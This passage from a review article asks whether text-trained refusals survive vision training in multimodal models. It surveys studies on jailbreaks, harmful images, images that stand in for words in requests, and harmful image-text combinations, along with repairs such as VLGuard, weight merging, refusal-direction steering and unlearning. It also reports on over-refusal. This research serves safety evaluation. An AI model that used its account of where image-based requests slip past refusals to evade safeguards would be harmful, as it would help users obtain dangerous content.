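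The first row should describe the same model as the main results, but its text rate is 58.6% instead of 54.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If repeated runs vary by about four points, the 17-point gain from freezing layers 6 to 14 is still probably real, but the apparent harm from freezing layers 15 to 31 may only be random variation.

### Attempts to restore refusals

If vision training removes refusals, a developer can try to train the model to refuse again. Zong and colleagues presented an early dataset for this, VLGuard, in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). It pairs images and questions with safe answers. Researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 1,000 VLGuard examples with other methods.

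Lee and colleagues tried VLGuard in two ways on LLaMA-2 Chat. In the multitask version, they mixed it into the visual instruction data, and in the sequential version, they fine-tuned on it afterwards. They also tried preference training with DPO, but on Tulu-2 7B, because Meta had already given LLaMA-2 Chat preference training, which would have made the effect hard to isolate. Tulu-2 7B has the same architecture but had received only supervised fine-tuning. They trained one version of it on text-only safety preferences (SafeRLHF) and another on preferences about images with text (SPA-VL).

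| Backbone and added safety training | Harmful responses, text | Harmful responses, images | Over-refusal | Accuracy on visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Tulu-2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Tulu-2, text preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
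| Tulu-2, image-text preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

Mixing VLGuard into the training data almost eliminated harmful answers on the image benchmarks but left the rate of harmful answers to text prompts at 44.8%. A developer who relied on the old text results and tested only with images would have missed this problem and approved the model.

The mixed model also did much worse on one image benchmark than its average suggests. It scored 0.4% and 0.0% on two of the benchmarks but 39.5% on the third, SIUO, where the danger often comes from combining a picture and a question that are harmless separately. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found similar limits. It trained several models on each of three datasets, including VLGuard and SPA-VL, and tested them on everyday hazards, many of which require the model to connect details in the picture with the question. Only SPA-VL improved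 every model, and the gains were small, at about 1% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Fine-tuning on VLGuard afterwards worked much better on harmful requests, but the model's over-refusal rate was 73.2%, even higher than the original LLaMA-2 Chat's, and its visual accuracy fell by about 22 points. Most of that loss comes from one benchmark, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the other two fell by only three to five points. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score around 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model could still interpret pictures but was refusing or answering in the wrong form, which still leaves users without a usable answer.

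With Tulu-2, text-only preference training cut the text rate by about 24 points but the image rate by less than five. Training on image-text preferences reduced both by much more, though over-refusal nearly tripled. The two datasets may also differ in size, topics and quality, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the images. Lee and colleagues give no result for Tulu-2 before vision training, so these trials don't show how much of the loss from vision training each method reversed.

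Some earlier studies found instead that text-only safety training protected multimodal models about as well as training on image-text pairs did, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025). Hu and colleagues attribute this finding to a flaw in the benchmarks, where the typed question often revealed what was dangerous about the picture, so a model could refuse without using the picture. The Tulu-2 figures fit this explanation. On FigStep, one of the benchmarks Lee and colleagues used, the harmful request is inside the image, and text-only training reduced the rate only from 94.8% to 87.6%.

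### Averaging two sets of weights

Lee and colleagues recommend a cheaper repair called weight merging. They took the cautious model that had learned from VLGuard afterwards and a second version of the vision model with extra training on image chats, which they called "Chatty". They then averaged the two, weight by weight:

θ_merged = α · θ_cautious + (1 − α) · θ_chatty

With α = 0.4, the merged model gave harmful responses to 0.3% of the text requests and 0.7% of the image requests. Its visual accuracy was 61.6%, less than three points below that of the vision model without safety training and far above that of the cautious model.

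The results are impressive but probably somewhat overstate how well merging works, because the researchers chose α using safety and accuracy scores on the same kinds of benchmark that they report. Merging also did less well with Vicuna, LLaVA's original backbone. Harmful responses again fell to about 1% and over-refusal was 31.1%, but visual accuracy dropped from 61.1% to 49.4%. A developer would have to test the merged model from scratch in any case, since its weights differ from those of both original models.

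### How far the result can be trusted

LLaMA-2 Chat is an unusual starting point because it refused 68% of XSTest's harmless questions. One could reasonably argue that vision training mainly made it refuse less indiscriminately, and that it lost many of its correct refusals along with the mistaken ones. *Safety Offset Learning* studies a similar process in text models, in which a model learns to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused and may then become more willing to answer harmful ones.

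The Vicuna results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. After vision training, Vicuna's harmful-response rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while its over-refusal rate barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. If vision training had only made the model less cautious in general, over-refusal should have fallen noticeably here too. However, all of the figures for the trained Vicuna are identical to those that Lee and colleagues list for the publicly released LLaVA-1.5, so they may describe that model, whose training data might not have gone through the same filter.

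Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the answers, which is another possible source of error. If it misses some kind of harm, examples of that kind stay in the training data and harmful answers of that kind go uncounted, so the true rate of harmful answers would be higher than reported. A judge can also wrongly flag vague or useless answers because the question was harmful. Such errors would affect the scores both before and after vision training, so they are unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in the text rate. The image figures are less certain, because the judge received the typed prompt and the answer but not the picture. It is also unclear how over-refusal was measured, because the paper describes the method as keyword matching in one place and as a check by GPT-4 in another.

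A bigger limitation is the experiment's narrow scope. It covers only 2023 models of about 7 billion parameters and one training recipe, which updates the language model and by default includes no safety examples. Lee and colleagues also tested four released models, including LLaVA-NeXT and Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision, and found harmful-response rates of 56% to 86% on text. They present this as evidence that the loss of safety is common, but they did not test the backbones of the three newer models, which may have been unsafe before vision training.

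Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), whom Lee and colleagues cite, also found that models with vision were more prone to jailbreaks than their language-model backbones. *MultiTrust* (2024), a broad benchmark of trustworthiness, likewise concluded that multimodal training compromises the alignment of the underlying language models. Its follow-up, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), bases a similar conclusion on a comparison of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. These two vision models were developed separately, so comparing them is much less direct than testing one model before and after vision training.

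### Newer models

Recent models refuse typed harmful requests far more often than LLaVA did. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten models direct harmful requests without an image and had GPT-4o judge whether the models refused. Nine of the ten refused more than 85% of the time. The rates for Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba built on its Qwen3 text models, were 85.6% with 2 billion parameters, 97.0% with 8 billion and 97.8% with 32 billion. None of the models refused more than 6.1% of ordinary harmless requests, so they were not simply refusing everything.

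In *MMAligner* (2026), the older models LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused 41.6% and 30.4% of text-only harmful prompts, while the newer Qwen2.5-VL and a vision version of Llama refused 82.0% and 76.2%. One likely reason is that developers now do more safety training after adding vision. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) says that LLaVA inherited its safety mainly from its language model, and that the developers of Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL began adding safety training after the vision and language parts were joined. However, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, still describe dedicated multimodal safety training as typically slight.

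However, high refusal rates don't show that the loss has gone away. Neither Li and colleagues nor *MMAligner* tested the text backbones on the same prompts. If Qwen3-VL-8B refuses 97.0% of harmful requests and its Qwen3 backbone refuses 99%, vision training has tripled the share that the model doesn't refuse. If the backbone refuses 95%, the version with vision is safer. Li and colleagues also tested direct requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, the harmful-response rate after vision training was more than twice as high on WildJailbreak as on SorryBench, so a model could still refuse nearly all direct requests and yet have become easier to jailbreak.

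Developers and independent testers compare matched pairs of models for ability. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) claims that its training data and strategy preserved the underlying model's language proficiency. The Kaitchup, an independent newsletter, compared Qwen2.5-VL with its base language model on common text benchmarks and found that multimodal training can improve accuracy. These results don't settle the safety question, because LLaMA-2 Chat also kept its average on ordinary text benchmarks while its harmful-response rate rose fivefold.

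Phi-4-Mini and Phi-4-multimodal are a matched pair with published safety figures, but Microsoft froze the language base, so comparing them can't show what happens when a developer retrains it. Testing that would require giving a text model such as Qwen3-8B and its counterpart with vision the same typed requests, with the same system prompt, settings and judge. The requests should include direct requests, jailbreaks, and harmless questions like XSTest's, so that a model can't score well just by refusing more.

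The choice of text model for this comparison also matters. If a developer retrains a backbone for vision before instruction tuning, the stage at which Meta first attached its Llama 3 adapter, and does the safety training afterwards, there are no refusals for vision training to erase. The finished model and the released text chat model then share a backbone but get their refusals from separate rounds of safety training. Comparing them would still show which is safer on text, but not whether vision training caused the difference.

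## Whether images trigger the safety behaviour learned from text

A model that reliably refuses typed requests may still answer when a request includes an image, but there is a reasonable argument that its refusals will carry over. If the model represents a photograph of a gun and the words "a photograph of a gun" in the same way internally, whatever it learned to do about the words should also apply to the photograph. A developer could then extend text results to images without collecting pictures of every kind of harm.

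### The argument from shared representations

The argument has three premises, and researchers can test each of them:

1. Refusal depends on the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute from the input. To test this, researchers change the hidden states directly and check whether refusals appear or disappear.
2. An image produces nearly the same hidden states as a description of it. To test this, they give the model matching images and descriptions and compare the vectors layer by layer.
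3. Any difference that remains does not affect refusal. To test this, they present the same harmful content both ways and count refusals, then remove the difference and count again.

Let h(x) be the hidden state at some layer for a typed request x, and h(x, v) the hidden state when an image v comes with it. Researchers often use the vector at the last position of the prompt, because the model starts its answer from there. Over N requests, the average shift that images cause is

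δ = (1/N) · Σ [h(x_i, v_i) − h(x_i)]

This shift is one way to measure the modality gap, the tendency of images and text to occupy separate regions of a model's vector space. *Fill the Gap* (2025) describes the gap in CLIP and similar models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The remaining difference makes most of the raw vectors unsuitable for searches that mix images and text. LLaVA gets its image vectors from a CLIP encoder, so a gap may exist before the language model processes anything.

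A refusal direction is also a difference between averages. D'Incà and colleagues calculate it from text alone:

r = (mean h over refused harmful requests) − (mean h over answered harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same method, then adds the direction to hidden states to induce refusals or subtracts it to suppress them. It treats the results as evidence that the direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it causes refusal.

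If refusal depended on this direction alone, a model would refuse whenever the score h · r̂ passed some threshold. Adding an image would change the average score by δ · r̂, so only the part of the shift along r̂ would matter. Suppose a harmful request scores 5 and the threshold is 3. If an image shifts the hidden state a long way at right angles to r̂, the score stays at 5 and the model still refuses. A much smaller shift of −3 along r̂ lowers the score to 2, and the model answers. A plot showing images and text far apart therefore doesn't prove that refusals will fail.

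### Harmless pictures with harmful requests

A harmless image can weaken a model's refusals. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave three models harmful typed requests along with ordinary photographs. The models were two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar open model, ShareGPT4V, all built on Vicuna with a CLIP encoder. They also tried each request alone, with a blank image, with random noise added to the photograph, and with a written caption in place of the photograph.

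The requests came from two sets. The first, VLSafe, has 1,110 openly harmful requests that a model can answer without using the picture. For the second, the researchers paired each of 330 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakLLMs collection with a photograph. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B, VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5 13B, VLSafe | ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5 7B, jailbreaks |
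|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% | 21.5% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% | 23.9% |
| Request and noisy photograph | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% | 25.8% |
| Request and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 12.7% |

A blank image raised the unsafe rate about as much as a photograph did, so the content of the pictures can't explain the failure. The comparison is also better controlled than most, because within each column the same model received the same requests. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the requests. On the jailbreaks, the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate was already fairly high without a photograph, and adding one less than doubled it.

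To look for a cause, the researchers took the hidden state at the last position of the top layer and plotted its two main directions of variation. Inputs with an image and inputs without one formed separate clusters. They then tried to undo the shift while the model was running, without changing any weights:

h* = h_o + α · (h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the hidden state for the request with its image, h_t for the request alone, and h_c for the request with a meaningless image. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Calculating a separate correction for each request reduced the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%. A single correction for all requests, calculated from held-out examples, reduced it to 5.4%. Scores on two ordinary visual benchmarks fell by about two points or less.

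This is good evidence that refusal depends on hidden states, but weaker evidence that the modality gap suppresses refusals. If the user's image is itself the meaningless one, h_o equals h_c, and with α = 1 the formula returns h_t, the state from which the model usually refuses. Correcting each request separately is therefore close to deleting the image.

The single correction is more informative because it comes from other examples. However, many of those examples were harmful requests that LLaVA refuses without an image and often answers with one, so the difference h_t − h_c probably contains some of the refusal direction as well as the effect of the image. Adding it may work partly by pushing the model towards refusal in general. The benchmark scores show that the models didn't start refusing everything, but an over-refusal test such as XSTest would have been a stricter check.

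### Harmful pictures and their captions

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied the case where the harm is in the picture. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a LLaVA model write a caption for each. They then told three vision models to describe the toxic content of either the picture or the caption, and gave the captions to the original text models too. These are the refusal rates for guns:

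| Vision model and its backbone | Backbone, caption | Vision model, caption | Vision model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, from Mistral-7B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP, from Vicuna-7B | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, from Qwen-7B-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

The other six categories follow the same pattern. The vision models' refusal rates on captions were at most three percentage points below those of their backbones, and no model refused more than 5.7% of the pictures in any category. In these tests, the models largely kept their backbones' refusal behaviour on text, but almost none of it transferred to images. Lee and colleagues had found large losses on text too, but they used a different backbone and their requests included many jailbreaks.

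The low refusal rates for pictures make the models look more dangerous than they are, because this test counts a refusal as a success even when describing the picture would do no harm, as with a photograph of a beer. The gap between captions and pictures is still informative because Xu and colleagues applied the same standard to both.

They next looked for the layers where a refusal begins. A model normally converts its hidden state into word probabilities only after the last layer. The researchers did this after every layer j and measured how much each word x had gained since the layer before:

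D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_(j−1)(x)]

They placed the start of the refusal at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more than any other word. The model's attention to the toxic words in the prompt peaked around the same layers. The researchers blocked that attention five layers at a time, and refusals fell most when they blocked it in the layers they had identified. This supports the first premise more directly than a plot of clusters could.

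The evidence for the second premise is weaker. In those layers, the average hidden state of a picture was much less similar to that of its caption than similarity scores from a separate CLIP model suggested, but scores from two different models don't share a scale, so this comparison is loose. The researchers also added the caption's average hidden state to every image position. This made the model refuse pictures more often, especially when they added it in those same layers. But the added vector came from text the model might well have refused, so this test has a similar weakness to Liu and colleagues' correction.

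Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a LLaVA-style model on Mistral-7B with an extra loss that pulled each picture's hidden states towards those of its caption at every layer. They did no safety fine-tuning on images. The new model refused 30.8% of the gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6. Across the seven categories, its refusal rate on pictures was about half to three quarters of Mistral's rate on captions.

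The method also gives the model a related text with each picture, retrieved from a database that includes 5,000 toxic texts. Some of the gain could come from the retrieved text, but Xu and colleagues report that the model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5 without it. The argument from shared representations seems partly right about how refusals could transfer, but ordinary vision training does not seem to make the representations similar enough.

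### Why the similarity may come too late

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, though they studied ordinary questions rather than refusals. They wrote five tasks, each with matching text and image versions. In one, the model counts the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The others cover arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

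The researchers looked for the circuit behind the text version of the task and the circuit behind the image version. Here, a circuit is the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for over 80% of the model's performance. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average.

Different components can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts between the text and image circuits. The parts that process the question and the parts that generate the answer were interchangeable. But swapping the parts that process the data, meaning the list or the picture, reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components.

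The vectors for a picture became more like those for the matching text in later layers, but by then the positions that produce the answer had already taken information from the picture. Copying the late image vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap between images and text. Copying helped text less in most cases, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

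If refusals work similarly, a model whose refusal mechanism responds to both text and images could still fail to refuse when the harmful content is in a picture, because that content isn't yet in a usable form at the relevant layers. This would fit the finding that refusals begin in particular layers. But this is still a conjecture, because Nikankin and colleagues tested no harmful requests and used only questions with one-word answers.

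### Features that respond to text and images

The best-known evidence for shared representations comes from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of the company's production models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few "features":

h ≈ b + Σ f_i(h) · d_i

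Each d_i is a direction in the vector space, f_i(h) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it, even though the researchers trained the autoencoders only on text. Features for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions behaved the same way. The paper reports that many features respond to a concept in both text and images, and that some features concern dangerous content such as making biological weapons.

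Templeton and colleagues picked the four examples because they were easy to interpret, so the examples don't show what share of features work for images. They also warn against concluding too much from a feature's existence, since a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies. Likewise, a model whose weapons feature responds to a photograph may not refuse to help the person who sent it.

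A shared feature is also compatible with a large modality gap. As a simplification, suppose the hidden states for a text and an image about the same concept are

h_text = m_text + c

h_image = m_image + c

The vector c represents the concept, and the m vectors represent whatever is specific to the input type. An autoencoder can find c in both text and image inputs. But if the refusal mechanism learned to respond to c when it appears with m_text, it may not respond when c appears with m_image.

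### A text refusal direction applied to images

D'Incà and colleagues calculated refusal directions from text, then asked several models to caption safe and unsafe images. In Gemma 3, the hidden states for both groups pointed strongly along the refusal direction, but the model refused only 0.1% of the safe images and 18.2% of the unsafe ones. A threshold on the projection h · r̂ learned from text would therefore poorly predict which images the model refuses.

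The researchers suspected that a component common to all images was hiding the difference between safe and unsafe ones. They estimated this component by averaging the hidden states for randomly coloured images, then subtracted the average from each test image's hidden state, a step they call centering. Safe and unsafe images then separated much better along the refusal direction from text. Because the coloured images show no objects, harmful or harmless, this correction is less likely than Liu and colleagues' to add a refusal signal of its own.

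They then used the centered score to steer the models. If the score was positive, they pushed the hidden state further along the refusal direction. Otherwise they left it alone. The table gives the share of images that each model refused to caption:

| Model | Safe images, before | Safe images, after | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
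| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

Without the centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. Steering reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a general benchmark of questions about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their accuracy.

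Before any steering, a direction calculated from text already separated unsafe images from safe ones in these models' hidden states. The models still captioned the unsafe images in most cases. A model can therefore share a concept between text and images without refusing the image as it would refuse the text.

### Unlearning on text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that safety training on text can transfer to images very well. They started from the idea that these models eventually combine all inputs in the language model, so teaching the language model not to produce harmful answers might be enough. Their method, called unlearning, minimises

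L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal

L_harm is the usual training loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. L_refuse makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, and L_normal keeps responses to harmless requests close to the original model's. The researchers used only text and did not change the vision encoder or projection layer.

They tested two LLaVA models on two sets of attacks that combine an image with a typed prompt. Llama Guard judged the answers:

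| Harmful responses | Before | After text-only unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, miniJailBreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, miniJailBreakV | 40.7% | 1.6% |

Accuracy on visual questions hardly changed. Three volunteers who judged answers without knowing which model wrote them reached similar conclusions. This check matters because Llama Guard sometimes flagged harmless answers.

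This result is easier to reconcile with the others if we consider the request and the answer separately. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to recognise certain requests, and a picture may not produce the internal state the model learned to recognise. Unlearning also makes harmful answers less likely, and those answers are text whether or not the request included an image. If the model begins a harmful answer, its own words become text input for the next step. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the unlearned model starts to comply with a request, then refuses mid-sentence. In the counting and arithmetic experiments, the parts of a circuit that generate answers were also interchangeable between text and images.

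This explanation is probably incomplete. Preference training also makes bad answers less likely, yet when Lee and colleagues used it with text alone, harmful responses to images barely fell. Unlearning may have worked better because it penalises harmful answers more strongly, or because the models, data and attacks were different. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time.

The variety of the training data mattered at least as much as whether it contained images. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on a diverse set of image attacks left a rate of 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces, almost the same as text-only unlearning. Fine-tuning on FigStep, which is small and contains only one kind of attack, left 61.1%. Text-only unlearning took just over two hours of training, compared with about 14.

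Xu and colleagues report that their method protected better against toxic pictures than Chakraborty and colleagues' method did. However, they tested the version of the latter trained on FigStep images, and the text-only version might have done better.

The "before" column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to reuse old results, because it shows how the LLaVA models responded to attacks with images after ordinary training. On harmful text requests, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 16.2%. The text and image tests used different requests, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the figures give no reason to think that the text result would have held for images.

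### Whether joint pretraining narrows the gap

Liu and colleagues suggest that images and text end up in separate regions because developers train the vision and language parts independently. If so, a model trained on both from the start should have a smaller gap. Measurements of hidden states in natively multimodal models are hard to find, and the few that bear on the question don't show that joint pretraining solves the problem.

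Gemma 3 is the most useful case because, according to Nikankin and colleagues, its language model learned from images during pretraining, whereas Qwen2-VL's started from the weights of a text-only model. Gemma 3 still had largely separate circuits for text and images. However, it uses a pretrained image encoder, so it is not native in Shukor and colleagues' sense, and a model trained entirely from scratch might behave differently.

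Gemma 3 also did badly in the refusal-direction experiments. D'Incà and colleagues measured how well the direction separated safe from unsafe images in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 before centering. All three scored low, and Gemma 3 showed almost no separation. The Gemma 3 model was about half the size of the other two and had different safety training, so its lower score doesn't show that joint pretraining made the gap larger. Qwen3.5, which Alibaba calls natively multimodal, still captioned more than three quarters of the unsafe images before steering.

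Some accuracy tests are more encouraging. *TokenSwap* (2026) uses "modality gap" for the accuracy a model loses when images replace some of the words in a question. Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest gap of the models tested, at 4.2%, while InternVL2-8B's reached 47.4%. Gemini's reported joint training may have helped, but Gemini-3-Flash is also a much stronger model, and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps. Accuracy tests also don't measure hidden states or refusals, and a model that understands an image perfectly could still fail to refuse.

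Claude 3 Sonnet's shared features don't settle the question, because Anthropic keeps many details of the model private and there is no comparable model with a different training history. The experiments on hidden states tested only open models that place image vectors in the input sequence, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma 3. Another common design, used in Llama 3.2 Vision, relies on cross-attention layers instead, which could shift the text's hidden states differently even when the language weights are frozen.

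A proper test would need two models with the same size, data and safety training that differ only in when images entered pretraining. Researchers could then compare the shift along the refusal direction, δ · r̂, and the refusal rates for pictures and matching captions. Until someone trains such a pair, a developer can repeat an existing text test with a blank image attached to every request. This needs no new pictures or access to hidden states, so it also works on closed models. A jump in harmful responses like LLaVA's would show that the text result does not transfer. If the rate stays the same, the developer still has to test requests in which the picture itself contains the harm.

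## What safety training and filters covered

Attaching a blank image to each request tests whether the presence of a picture alone weakens refusals. When the picture contains part of the request, the result depends on what the developer included in safety training and testing. The developer has direct evidence only for inputs like those it used in that work. For other inputs, it relies on the model to generalise, which LLaVA and similar models often failed to do.

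An evaluator cannot tell from a model's architecture, whether adapter-based or natively multimodal, how many refusal examples contained an image or what those images showed.

### Screenshots, substitutions and combinations

An image can carry a harmful request in at least three ways, and old text results bear on them to different degrees.

A user can send a request as a screenshot instead of typing it. Because the wording is the same in both, a developer can convert a whole text test into images and compare refusal rates. If the model reads the words correctly, any difference comes from the format.

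In a substitution, a picture replaces one or two words of a sentence, such as a picture of a knife for the word "kill". The new version still has a text counterpart, but the match is looser because the model has to work out which word the picture stands for. A knife could also mean "cut" or "cook", so someone has to check that the new version keeps the original meaning.

In a harmful combination, the text and the image are each harmless alone but harmful together. For example, someone might photograph a mushroom picked in the woods and ask how long to fry it. If the species is deadly, a recipe could kill them. A text test could describe the same situation by naming the species, but few will, and naming it spares the model from having to recognize the mushroom. A high refusal rate on typed requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle such combinations.

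*Cross-Modality Safety Alignment* (2024) named this problem "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output" and introduced the SIUO benchmark. After training that included VLGuard, whose images are of a different sort, LLaMA-2 Chat did well on two other benchmarks but still often failed on SIUO.

The failure rate on harmful requests with images can be split the same way:

f_image = w_s · f_s + w_r · f_r + w_c · f_c

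Here w_s, w_r and w_c are the shares of screenshots, substitutions (replaced words) and combinations, and each f is the failure rate for that type. Suppose a developer measures a 1% failure rate on both screenshots and substitutions but never tests combinations, which make up a fifth of the requests. Then f_image could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. Testing more screenshots would not narrow that range much.

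### Newer tests of combined evidence

A model can also refuse correctly for the wrong reason. In the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues criticised, the typed question alone often revealed the danger, so a model could refuse without using the image. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can detect such refusals.

One dataset contains 1,181 pairs of an image and a text, each labeled with the evidence that makes it safe or unsafe. The risk may come from the typed text, from words, objects or a scene in the picture, or from the text and picture together. The right response to each pair is to answer, answer with caution, warn, or refuse. The dataset also includes 2,452 altered versions, most of which change the text, the words in the picture or a single object. A model that refused because of a dangerous object should stop refusing when that object is removed. A model that reacts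 only to a typed keyword will refuse both versions, and one that misses the object will answer both.

Li and Liu tested eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Qwen models:

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the original pair has the right severity | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Warns or refuses on the unsafe pair, answers the safe version | 30.4% | 58.4% |
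| Right severity and risk source, with evidence at least partly right | 6.1% | 29.3% |

The best model's 47.2% error rate covers both harmful answers and excessive caution, and the benchmark includes harmless requests that only look sensitive. The results also pool all sources of risk, including text alone, so they aren't failure rates for combinations.

The results call for some caution because GPT-5.4 supplied many of the labels and also judged the answers, without seeing the images. However, in a blinded check of 200 records, human annotators agreed with 92.5% of its decisions about the models' ordinary responses. The benchmark's low scores come from fairly ordinary inputs, not a collection of jailbreaks, and suggest that even recent models often fail to base a safe response on the right part of the input.

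### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4V

In 2023, OpenAI made an early, well-documented attempt to extend text safety work to images for GPT-4V. It turned known jailbreaks into screenshots and reused its GPT-4 tests on self-harm, erotic content and violence, replacing words in each prompt with up to two pictures.

OpenAI built training data in much the same way. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each text example, and OpenAI replaced them with images from the web. Human reviewers removed low-quality examples to make sure the rest kept their original meaning. OpenAI also paired the examples with various system messages so that the model would still refuse under different instructions. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

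OpenAI describes its aim as refusing prompts whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together. Substitutions, which replace the worst words of a harmful sentence with pictures, literally fit this description because the remaining text is harmless and so is a picture of a knife. To recover the harmful sentence, the model only has to put the missing words back. The mushroom photograph doesn't stand for a missing word, so a high refusal rate on substitutions gives little reason to expect the right answer about it.

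OpenAI could not start from text tests for requests about people, because a question such as "Who is this?" is harmless until it comes with a photograph of a stranger. It trained new refusals for requests to identify a person, infer sensitive traits such as race, or draw conclusions that the picture doesn't support, such as someone's personality type. Its red team supplied the examples for the unsupported conclusions. To test identification, OpenAI used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to represent private individuals.

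| GPT-4V test | Text counterpart | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of a text refusal set, with OpenAI's refusal system on | The same words, typed | 100% |
| Illicit advice | The sentence before substitution | 97.2% |
| Identifying a person | None | Over 98% |
| Unsupported conclusions about a person | None | 100% |

The last two rows show that a developer can cover harmful combinations of image and text that it can identify in advance. Questions about photographs of faces are a narrow, recognisable class, so OpenAI could collect examples and train on them. Harmful combinations in general don't form such a class, because any detail of any picture may make the combination harmful.

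New refusals can also block useful requests, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that loss. Blind and low-vision people who tried GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes repeatedly asked it to describe faces, including their own and those of people they met. OpenAI was working on ways to describe faces to them without naming anyone, and called its refusals in this area "fairly broad but imperfect".

OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes produced praise when the user showed a picture of a hate figure or a lesser-known group's symbol. It also recognised the historical meaning of one symbol but missed its modern use by extremists. A refusal that depends on a name doesn't help if the model fails to connect the picture with that name, and tests using screenshots or substitutions wouldn't necessarily reveal this gap.

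### OpenAI's image tests in 2026

OpenAI still tests images separately, but in fewer categories than text. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports text results for eight categories of disallowed content and image results for four: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The image table doesn't cover violent or nonviolent illicit behaviour, so it has no current figure to compare with GPT-4V's 97.2%.

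The image tests use disallowed requests that combine text and a picture. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, avoided unsafe answers in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the category. OpenAI does not report separate results for screenshots, substitutions and combinations, so a model could score high and still be weak on one of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update from August reports text and image results for six model versions, which makes it possible to ask whether they rise and fall together. The table gives the share of answers that were not unsafe:

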